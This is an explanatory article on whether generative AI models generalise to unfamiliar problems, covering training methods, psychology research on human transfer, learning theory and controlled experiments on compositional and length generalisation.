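# Whether generative AI models can solve unfamiliar problems, and what general intelligence requires

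## How generative models learn, and what makes a problem new

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or other data resembling the data it learned from. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is used in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model learns any rules of grammar, arithmetic or chess by predicting patterns in an enormous amount of text, rather than having them written in by programmers.

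People disagree about what a model learns from that process. Some think it can only rework problems it has already met in some form, while others think it acquires knowledge and methods that carry over to unfamiliar problems, much as a person's do. This matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the breadth and level of human ability, because a system that could not handle unfamiliar problems would hardly qualify.

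### From predicting text to solving problems

Training starts with text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then looks at the token that really came next and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. For a text of T tokens the usual measure of error is

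L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of 50% takes a penalty of 0.69 at that position. At 1% the penalty is 4.6. Training repeats this step over trillions of tokens, and that is most of what happens.

Learning to predict the next token can teach a model more than turns of phrase. Suppose the text contains "58,213 + 17,949 =", so that the next tokens are 76,162. There are about eight billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and the training text contains only a small fraction of them. A model that memorised sums would keep incurring the training penalty on the rest, which a model whose weights implemented something like column addition would avoid. Training may find such a procedure, or only a patchwork of methods that mostly works.

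After this stage, the model is good at continuing documents but not especially good at answering questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings. In recent years they have added a lot of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests, and writes many attempts. The program marks each attempt, and training shifts the weights towards the choices made in the successful ones. Nobody has to write out the steps of a solution. This method favours fields where a program can easily check answers, especially mathematics and programming, so a model's success there is weaker evidence about fields where no program can mark the answer.

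Models trained this way tend to write out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a model trained to rely on this text a reasoning model. A language model uses a roughly fixed amount of computation on each token, so a longer chain lets it do more computation and gives it room to try an approach and drop it. Developers can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the most common answer. Both methods use more computation at answer time without changing the model's weights.

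A model can also learn a task while answering a prompt. Given 3 ▲ 4 = 19, 2 ▲ 5 = 17 and 6 ▲ 1 = 13, and asked for 4 ▲ 4, it may work out that ▲ means "multiply the two numbers, then add both of them", which gives 24. This is called in-context learning. The model learns from the examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, so the new skill lasts only as long as the prompt does.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, for instance by running the code it writes. A test score measures the model and its harness together. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. An obvious example is a published exam with its answer key, and subtler ones include a translation, a forum thread that discusses the solution, or the same puzzle with the names changed. Developers seldom publish their full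 training data, so outsiders can rarely rule out contamination, and a correct answer to a published problem may be just recall.

### Three senses of "new"

Whether generative AI can solve new problems depends heavily on what is new about them. For example, a solver, human or machine, might have learned column addition, how to find the remainder after division, and the days of the week.

A solver asked to add 58,213 and 17,949 has very likely never seen that sum, but it is a new instance of a familiar kind of problem. The solver doesn't need to discover a new method, because the known procedure for addition gives 76,162.

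Now suppose today is Tuesday and the question is what day it will be in 58,213 + 17,949 days. The solver has to see that the days of the week repeat every seven days, do the addition, divide by 7 and count forward from Tuesday by the remainder, which is 2. The answer is Thursday. Each step is familiar and only the combination is new, so the difficulty is in choosing the right steps and putting them in order.

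A final example is adding every whole number from 1 to 76,162 with pencil and paper in five minutes. Adding them one by one would take 76,161 additions, far too many for the time allowed. The solver needs a method nobody has taught them, such as pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Each of the 38,081 pairs adds up to 76,163, so the total is 2,900,363,203.

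Whether a problem is new depends on what the solver has already seen. The story of how the young Carl Friedrich Gauss found the pairing trick appears in schoolbooks, so for anyone who has read it, the last question is another instance of a known method. The story almost certainly appears many times in a language model's training data. A model that can run code doesn't even need the trick, because it can add the numbers one by one in a fraction of a second. The same question can therefore test invention, memory or brute force, depending on what the solver knows and which tools it has.

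It is possible to guess what someone solving an arithmetic puzzle has seen before, but much harder to guess this for a model trained on a large part of the internet. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is a 2024 essay on whether language models can reason in general. In a later note, its author reported knowing of no good account of what lies inside or outside a model's training distribution (the range of examples it learned from).

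### How often people manage it

People are the obvious standard of comparison, and they are worse than one might expect at applying old learning to new tasks, which psychologists call transfer. Near transfer happens between similar settings, as when an exam repeats the kind of problem a student practised at home. Far transfer happens between settings that look unrelated.

The best-known experiments on far transfer use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that doctors cannot operate on. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. A neat solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine only there. Two of Duncker's 42 subjects found this solution, both after prompting.

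Before showing students the puzzle, Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave them a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads to it. He splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and converge on the fortress. Of the students who had the story at hand and were told to try using it, 76% produced at least a partial version of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of students who saw no story.

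In a later version of the experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a test of recall, and tried the tumour problem after a short break. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint solved it, compared with three of the 15 who were told nothing. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and reported that they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had remembered the general's story about equally well, so most of the students without the hint had what they needed in memory but failed to notice that it applied.

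They did better without the irrelevant stories, with 43% solving the problem before any hint and 76% by the end. These groups were small, and Gick and Holyoak cautioned that they had used only one target problem, but the general pattern seems solid. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) put the typical solution rates in this line of work at about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and no hint, and 75% after a hint. On those figures, perhaps one student in five made the connection unaided, and even that may overstate their ability, since presenting a story right before a puzzle is itself a kind of clue.

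Comparing examples can help people apply a known solution to a new problem. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, had some students read two stories with the same structure, the general's and one about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw water on a blaze all at once. The students also wrote down what the stories had in common. They solved the tumour problem more often than students given one relevant story, both before and after a hint, and those who described the shared principle well did best. Much of the benefit seems to come from comparing the stories. When Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, repeated the design, 47% of students who compared two relevant stories solved the problem before a hint, compared with 16% of those who read both stories without comparing them.

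The gain disappeared after a short delay. In a second experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak put half an hour of unrelated questionnaires between the stories and the puzzle, and the rate among students who had compared the stories fell to 11%. After a week it was 7%. Both figures are close to the 10% expected from people who had read no story. The researchers did restore transfer after a week's delay, but they had to add a third story, ask pointed questions about the stories and reword the puzzle.

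Surface resemblance makes people much more likely to apply a known solution to a new problem. Holyoak and Koh tested students who had met the tumour problem in their psychology textbook several days earlier. The new task was to use lasers to repair the filament inside a sealed light bulb without breaking the glass. Lasers resemble the rays in the tumour problem much more than an army does. With no hint, 81% found the converging solution, compared with 10% of students whose textbook lacked the tumour problem.

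Some psychologists, including Detterman (1993), have concluded from results like these that people generally do not carry what they learn in one situation over to another. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, thought such disputes remained unresolved because the two sides were comparing different things. They replaced the single scale from near to far with nine dimensions. Three concern what transfers, such as the kind of skill and how much the task relies on memory. The other six concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social situation and the medium. The fortress story is far from the tumour problem in field but near in place and time. A longer delay was part of the reason transfer failed in Catrambone and Holyoak's work. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions and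 no tests under many others. They considered it misguided to look for a single measure of how well people transfer what they learn.

The difference between noticing a relevant method and applying it is useful for judging machines. A model that uses a relevant method only after someone mentions it is behaving like most of the Michigan undergraduates. A model that still cannot use the method after a plain hint has a more serious problem, because about three-quarters of the students could. It would also be unfair to compare a model given no tools and one attempt with an idealised person who always sees the connection.

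### Pattern matching or general skill

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes the dispute as it stood in 2024. François Chollet, who created the ARC visual puzzles, held that language models only appear to reason. He thought they had seen so many problems that they could nearly always find a pattern to match, and that no increase in size would let them solve a truly novel one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected further scaling of the same approach to reach human level. The argument about sums above supports this kind of optimism: general skills predict the data better than memorised cases do, so training that rewards good prediction will tend to produce them.

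The two accounts lead to different predictions. If models match patterns, their scores should drop sharply when a problem is reworded but its logic is kept, or when contaminated questions are removed from a test. They should make more errors on rarer problems, failing easy but unusual ones while solving hard but common ones. They should also fail at new combinations of parts they handle reliably, and no model, however large, should solve problems that need a new method. If models acquire general skills, rewording should have little effect, errors should increase with a problem's real difficulty, and training in one field should improve performance in others. Models should also occasionally find a new method.

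Some failures fit both accounts. The essay cites a point about reliability from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and a task needs 15 correct steps in a row. If the errors are independent, its chance of finishing is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The model would fail more often than not even if it had every required skill, and a modest gain in reliability would make it look as if it had suddenly learned to reason. To distinguish this from a true inability to combine skills, researchers have to measure the success rate on each step separately and check whether the model does worse on the full task than those rates predict.

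The accounts are also compatible. Column addition is a very abstract pattern, and a model may well use an abstract procedure for one kind of problem and memorised cases for another. The essay's author treated generality as a matter of degree and was unsure at first how generally models could reason. He had been most impressed by their poor performance on tasks such as rearranging coloured blocks, especially when researchers disguised the wording. Within four months, newer models had overturned essentially all of that evidence. Looking back after a year and a half, he judged the case for general reasoning significantly stronger, though he still saw limits.

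That record is strong evidence against claims that those particular tasks are impossible for language models. It is weaker evidence about what the models learned, because each new generation also has more training data, and a problem that lay outside the old model's training may lie inside the new one's. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and cited Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out correct answers with his hoof for years. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered how he did it by having people ask him questions they couldn't answer themselves. Hans then failed, because he had been watching the questioner's posture to know when to stop tapping.

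## What mathematical theory says about learning beyond the data

A learner must go beyond its data to answer a question it has never seen. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out a good deal about when this can succeed. Their results apply to every learning program that meets certain assumptions, so nobody needs to guess what a particular model saw in training. But it is hard to tell whether the assumptions fit real models and problems.

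### Why data alone cannot fix the answer

Suppose a learner has to discover a rule that takes two bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs one bit. The learner has seen the right output for three of the four possible inputs.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 11 | ? |

Two rules fit these examples. "Output 1 if at least one bit is 1" gives 1 for the missing case, while "output 1 if the bits differ" gives 0. The data give no reason to prefer either rule.

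More data of the same kind doesn't help a learner predict the outputs for inputs it still hasn't seen. With three bits, there are eight possible inputs and 256 possible rules for assigning each input a 0 or a 1. After the learner has seen the outputs for five inputs, eight rules still fit. For each unseen input, four of those rules output 1 and four output 0, so any guess is right under half of them. David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996, and it is now called a no-free-lunch theorem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner, including the best neural network, has 50% accuracy on unseen examples when averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems.

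The theorem depends on giving every possible rule equal weight, and almost all possible rules are patternless lists of answers, in which a learner can infer nothing about the remaining entries from those it has seen. One way to measure pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. At most one string in 524,288 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real data do contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of ordinary image and table datasets so far that they could reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the labels were random.

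### What a preference for simple rules changes

Learning can work if the learner prefers simple rules and the world tends to supply them. A rule that is wrong in 1% of cases has about one chance in 23,000 of agreeing with 1,000 random examples by luck. Given enough candidate rules, some bad ones will get through anyway. But there are at most 2ᵏ rules with a description of k bits, so a short rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to be a fluke. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the standard form of this argument for a rule that fits every training example:

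error ≤ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Here k is the length of the rule in bits, n is the number of independent examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples has an error of at most 0.7%, with 99% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on how many longer rules the learner could have expressed, so a huge and flexible network need not be at a disadvantage. However, the guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the training examples, which the previous section called new instances.

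Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the ideal version of the preference for simpler explanations. The learner considers every program that might have generated the data and gives each a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards the programs that contradict the data and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. If some computable process generates the data, the learner's total expected squared error stays finite even over an endless sequence. No computer can run the method, because no general procedure can determine what every program will output. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later used the same weighting in a formal measure of intelligence.

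Even this ideal learner depends on the programming language in which it measures length. In the two-bit example, "at least one bit is 1" is the shorter rule in a language with a built-in "or", and "the bits differ" is shorter in a language with a built-in test for difference. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which matters little after a million examples but can determine the answer after three. Preferring simpler rules is therefore still an assumption about the world, though it has worked very well so far.

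Neural networks seem to have some of this preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and the preference was stronger in better versions of the model. Networks with random weights had the same tendency before any training. Networks designed for images also generalised on tables about airline delays and clicks on adverts. These results make the no-free-lunch theorem a weak objection to general-purpose learning, but they don't show that the simplest rule for a network will be the one a person intended.

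### Learning from a prompt

In-context learning has the same difficulty, because a few examples in a prompt are rarely enough to determine a rule. There are two main theories of how models learn from them despite this.

The first treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. The training text came from many different tasks, some more common than others, so to predict the next token well a model has to guess which task the prompt comes from. The ideal prediction is

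p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D)

where D is the set of examples in the prompt, x is the new question, y is a possible answer and the sum runs over the possible tasks t. The weight p(t | D) is larger for tasks that were common in training and that explain the examples well.

Suppose that in the training data the symbol ▲ meant addition 60% of the time, multiplication 30% and raising to a power 10%. The example 2 ▲ 2 = 4 fits all three. An ideal model asked for 3 ▲ 2 would then assign probabilities of 60% to 5, 30% to 6 and 10% to 9. A second example, 3 ▲ 3 = 9, rules out everything except multiplication.

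On this theory, no number of examples in the prompt can teach a model a task that had no weight after training. The rule from the previous section, "multiply the two numbers, then add both of them", would be impossible for a model that knew only those three meanings. A rare task needs more examples. If it starts out a million times less likely than a rival, and each example is twice as probable under it as under the rival, it needs 20 examples to become equally likely. But if a model had also learned how to combine operations, the rule would have some weight from the start, so the theory allows for new combinations.

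The second theory is that the network carries out something like gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting weights in training, while it reads the prompt. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from them, giving more weight to those that match. Now take a simple learner that predicts y as w · x, starts with w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on its squared error. Its prediction for a new x is

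ŷ = η · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is the step size. This is also a sum over earlier examples, weighted by how well each xᵢ matches x, so a simplified attention layer can compute it exactly. Given the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 and a step size of 0.2, the formula gives 30 for an input of 10, which is correct for "multiply by 3". Further layers can take further steps.

This theory predicts that the network could learn "multiply by 743" from a prompt even if no training task used that number, because the procedure works for any multiplier. But it could fail on a familiar rule with unfamiliar inputs. If the examples are 10 → 30 and 20 → 60 and the step size is still 0.2, the formula estimates the multiplier as 300 instead of 3. The network would also fail on rules that a few such steps cannot fit.

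Both theories can be true of the same network, because one describes what good predictions look like and the other a way to compute them. But the match between attention and gradient descent is exact only for simplified networks and simple numerical tasks, so it is weak evidence that a commercial language model learns a new word game this way.

### What one pass can compute

A transformer with 100 layers uses all 100 on any prompt, short or long. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of sequential steps in one pass is fixed. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, one pass can compute no more than a threshold circuit of fixed depth, whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. Such circuits can still do a lot, including multiplying long numbers and sorting long lists.

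In a single pass, generative AI models probably cannot follow an arbitrarily long chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. For example, given five numbered cups and a list of instructions that each rearrange them, finding the final order in one pass seems to need a deeper network as the list grows. A large enough network could still handle any particular length. The limit is only probable because its proof rests on a conjecture that computer scientists widely believe but have not proved.

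A chain of thought removes this limit. The model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction and reads it back before the next, so 1,000 instructions get at least 1,000 passes. If the chain's length can grow as some fixed power of the input's length, a suitable transformer can do any computation that an ordinary computer can do in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the input's length. Arguments that transformers cannot reason because their depth is fixed therefore apply only to a model that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

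A model can write a long chain of reasoning and still get the answer wrong. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring reasoning by whether a model can solve problems that need more complex solutions than any in its training data. For example, a model trained on Roman numerals such as IV and XX might be tested on LXXXIX. The length of a question does not determine how complex its solution is, since a long row of repeated letters can be trivial and a short logic puzzle can need many steps. The researchers argued that more training data alone cannot solve the problem, because the training set will always leave out some harder case.

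Any finite training set fits more than one rule, but it doesn't follow that models must fail on harder cases. A model that learned the general procedure for column addition from sums of up to 20 digits could apply it to 21-digit sums. More data might help by ruling out alternatives to that procedure. Samiei and colleagues are right that something besides the data has to favour the general procedure over a rule that works only up to 20 digits.

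### Expressing a rule and learning it

The results about chains of thought show that suitable weights exist, but training may find other weights that fit the data equally well. Yang and colleagues give a small example in which the intended rule accepts a string if it consists of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training strings have at most four bits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A learner that can express the intended rule but prefers short rules may list those two strings instead, because the list is shorter. The list fits every training example but wrongly rejects 000111.

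They then asked whether the same thing happens to models that reason step by step. Consider add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result is kept. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. An ordinary chain of thought puts all the work into one growing text, or trace, and the model can read all of it at every step. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subtask, solves it there and passes only the answer back.

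On problems like those in training, the difference between the recursive model and a transformer that reads the full trace hardly matters. Yang and colleagues proved that the transformer can imitate the recursive model with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant-factor increase in weights. This lengthens the description of the rule by roughly a constant factor, so the error bound above changes by about the same factor.

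On other problems, the extra text can do harm. Suppose that in every training example, the number returned by an inner subtask happens to equal the final answer. Copying that number is a simpler rule than doing the calculation, and a model with access to the whole trace can learn it. The recursive model can't learn this rule because the number isn't visible when it answers.

Their main theorem applies when the full-trace model has found a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the subtask's own text. In that case, the model must get at least one subtask right inside a training trace and wrong when the same subtask appears alone. The proof is by contradiction. If the rule gave the same answers without the surrounding text, it would itself be a fitting rule that uses only the subtask's text, and it would be shorter than the shortest such rule.

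Yang and colleagues tested this by training small six-layer transformers on the same expressions in both formats. The longest training traces had 595 tokens. Up to that length, both models were at least 99.6% accurate.

| Length of test trace, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Full-trace model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
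| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

At the longer lengths, the full-trace model did about as well as guessing a digit at random. To find out what it had learned, the researchers planted six shortcuts in the training data that stopped working at test time. When the shortcut was to copy an inner result, the full-trace model gave that result 92.7% of the time and was right 7.0% of the time, while the recursive model was right 87.3% of the time. Across all six shortcuts, the full-trace model's accuracy was between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model's was between 86.0% and 99.7%.

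This is good evidence that a model can have the capacity for a general rule, score almost perfectly in training and still learn something else. It is weaker evidence about how often large language models do so, because the researchers put the shortcuts there on purpose. They also supplied the division into subtasks, which is often the hard part of an unfamiliar problem. A separate context would hurt performance if the subtask depended on the surrounding text. The guarantee covers new combinations of familiar subtasks, not the invention of new methods. Giving subtasks separate contexts is still practical, and many current AI systems already do it.

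### A claimed proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Some researchers think theory rules out much more. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove that training on human data cannot produce a human-like intelligence in any realistic amount of time. They concluded that systems built within the next few decades would be "decoys", astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

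In their argument, a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She needs a program below some maximum size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. Her method only has to produce such a program with a small but non-negligible probability. This task seems much easier than the real one. If it is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow explosively as situations become more complex, the real task should be harder still.

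The proof connects her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives sample inputs with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than chance. The task is to tell which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method, someone could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and repeated failure would suggest the second. This would solve an intractable problem efficiently, so van Rooij and colleagues concluded that her method cannot exist.

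*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identified a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof runs it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on samples from other sources. The proof therefore has to assume a method that works on every such source to reach its contradiction, which is far more than a human-like system requires. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no efficient method can learn everything.

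Guerzhoy also pointed out that the proof uses no facts about people. Replacing human behaviour with photographs would "prove" that no program can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a well-known labelled collection, but neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The same argument would rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

I find this objection decisive against the proof as it stands. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the proof covers a vast range of possible problems, and the hard ones may never arise in the real world. Dr. Ingenia's perfect data make her task easier than the real one, but her method must also work on any source, which makes it harder. The result therefore doesn't set a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

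Van Rooij and colleagues argue that current systems look human-like only in undemanding tests, and that their errors multiply as situations become more complex. Critical testing is a good idea regardless. But their theorem sets a very low bar for success, and language models already predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns situations that grow without limit, but it makes it hard to believe that human behaviour is unlearnable in the sense the proof requires. The theorem also covers only learning to imitate people from samples of their behaviour. A model that learns mathematics by having a program check its answers has another source of information, and could solve unfamiliar problems without behaving much like a person.

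Guerzhoy did not claim to have proved the opposite, that learning human-like intelligence is feasible. To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that important parts of it are hard to learn. One candidate he considered is people's ability to follow complicated algorithms, including ciphers, with pen and paper. But neither a machine learner nor a person would be able to work out the rule of a good cipher from its inputs and outputs alone.

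## Experiments that control what a model was trained on

Researchers who train a model themselves can choose every example it is trained on, so they know exactly which problems are new to it. Outsiders rarely know this about a commercial model. Training a large language model from scratch is very expensive, so most of these experiments use small models and artificial tasks, and a small model's failure may be weak evidence about a large one. A cheaper option is to take a finished open model and control only its last stage of training. The researchers then know what is new relative to that stage, but not what was in the earlier training data.

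### Combining known parts

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) made experiments of this kind on neural networks well known. Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. The networks got nearly everything right when the test commands came from the same mix as the training commands. In another version, the training commands included "jump" only on its own but used the other verbs in many combinations. The networks then almost never got commands such as "jump twice" right.

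Five years later, the same two researchers found that a different kind of training could largely fix this. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages. Each gave the same words different meanings, so the network had to work out each language from a few examples. It then interpreted new combinations about as accurately as human volunteers, but still failed when the answer had to be longer than those in training.

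In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether step-by-step reasoning helps with such problems. Their artificial world, DataAlchemy, consists of four-letter strings and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other shifts each letter one position to the right and brings the last letter to the front, so ABCD becomes DABC. A problem names two operations to carry out in order, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. The standard model was a tiny version of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) with about 50,000 weights, not counting its vocabulary table.

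The model solved every problem when the test used the same pair of operations as the training. A model trained on three of the four possible pairs got 0.01% of problems right on the fourth.

When the missing pair was two shifts, the model always wrote the intermediate string correctly but almost always got the answer wrong. In every training problem that began with a shift, the second step was a letter change, so the model had probably learned to do a letter change next. Given ABCD, it would correctly write DABC and then QNOP, although the right answer is CDAB. A letter change gives the right answer only for strings such as ANAN, where it has the same effect as a shift. These make up 26 of the 456,976 possible strings, or 0.006%, which is about the success rate the researchers measured.

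Written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. A model that had learned to do the two operations in one order was given problems that asked for the reverse order. It kept using the order it had learned, so its intermediate strings were wrong, but its answers were all correct because the order doesn't affect the result.

Models also failed on problems of unfamiliar length. A model trained only on four-letter strings got none right with three or five letters, and it tended to add or drop letters to bring its working back to the familiar length. Models trained on two-step problems failed on problems with one or three steps. Noise in the question also reduced accuracy, mainly when it affected the letters or the names of the operations. This is less surprising, because changing a letter changes the question.

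Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" and that the same principles apply to large models. The first conclusion fits their own models well, but the second is much less certain. Training on two operations and three pairs gives a model hardly any reason to prefer "do what each instruction says" to a short list of special cases, and the theory of simple rules would predict such a shortcut. Large models, by contrast, have seen a vast number of operations in many combinations. The researchers got similar results with other model sizes, but they did not train those models on more varied data.

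One of their results suggests the opposite. Further training on a 0.015% share of examples of the missing kind was enough for the model to handle new operations and combinations. On a full set of 456,976 strings, that would be about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, but the model could not have memorised the remaining answers from so few examples, so it must have learned a rule that covered them.

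### Unfamiliar maps and longer routes

*Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* notes that a person who can find the shortest route through New York can do the same with a map of Paris. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small transformer could likewise apply route-finding learned on one map to another. They first trained it on random walks through several grid maps, so it could learn which points were connected. They then taught it shortest routes on only one of those maps, which had 2,000 points. Given a start and an end, the model had to write out every move (north, south, east or west) without intermediate reasoning.

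On maps where it had never practised finding shortest routes, the model succeeded more than 90% of the time, provided the routes were no longer than those in training. It averaged 94% on three such maps even when trained on only a fifth of the available examples. This is clear evidence that the model learned a rule that carries over to new maps, which the DataAlchemy models did not. The maps were not wholly unfamiliar, though, because the model had already trained extensively on wandering routes through them.

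The results were different for longer routes. The researchers split each long route into two halves, both within the range of lengths the model was trained on, and tested the model on each half and on the whole route.

| Success rate | Routes of 21 to 30 moves | Routes of 31 to 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| One half by itself | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route | 77.4% | 53.0% |
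| Whole route, when the model could solve both halves | 81.1% | 58.9% |

Multiplying errors explain only part of this decline. With 89.3% success on each half, the model should have solved about 80% of whole routes (0.893²), but it solved only 53%. It often failed to produce the whole route in one attempt even when it could solve both halves.

Letting the model try ten times and keeping the shortest route raised its scores, but they still fell as routes grew longer. Adding routes of 32 or 34 moves to the training data worked much better, raising success on 30-move routes to nearly 90% when they made up about 1% of the data. Routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 moves lowered success.

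This test is harsh because it bans intermediate reasoning, and a chain of thought adds a lot to what a transformer can compute. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that on simple visual planning tasks, longer solutions remained difficult even with a chain of thought, but the right kind of chain greatly improved accuracy. A model may also be able to produce its own harder examples. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tried this on mazes with increasingly long routes, and found that filtering the model's answers before training on them significantly improved generalisation. So the failure on longer routes looks more like a weakness of one way of training and testing than a fixed limit.

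Tong and colleagues also found that the variety of questions matters a lot. With the same number of examples, a model that saw one answer to each of many questions scored 94% on new maps, while a model that saw 32 answers to each of fewer questions scored 82%. They checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, using about 1,000 physics problems from a mathematics dataset. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 77% when the problems covered as many sets of operations as possible, but only to 70% when they used ten solutions to each of fewer problems. This may partly explain why models trained on much of the internet generalise better than models trained on two operations.

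### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Competition mathematics offers more realistic tests. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 templates from which a program can generate problems with answers. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, using 1,000 problems at a time. They then tested it on harder problems of the same type, problems that combined two practised skills, and problems that called for a new strategy.

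A pair of their counting problems shows how a new strategy differs from a harder instance. One training problem asks how many different five-letter words a person can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. The familiar method is to go through the cases:

- With three c's, the other two letters are aa, at or tt, which give 10, 20 and 10 arrangements. That makes 40.
- With two c's, the other three letters are aat or att, with 30 arrangements each. That makes 60.
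- With one c, the other letters must be aatt, which gives 30.

A word without a c is impossible, since only four other letters are available. The total is 130.

The matching test problem provides n − 1 copies of each of three letters and asks for the number of words of length n. Going through the cases is no longer practical by hand, because even n = 20 gives 228 possible combinations of letter counts. It is much easier to count all the words that would be possible without the limit on copies, then subtract those that break it. Without the limit, each of the n positions could hold any of the three letters, giving 3ⁿ words. Only the three words that repeat one letter n times break the limit, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3, which is 3,486,784,398 when n is 20.

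How much training helped with harder problems of a familiar type varied widely between tasks. On logic puzzles about who owns what, the model started at 30% and gained 61 percentage points at the difficulty it was trained on and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For finding the highest common factor of two numbers, its accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3%, even after training on all four easier levels.

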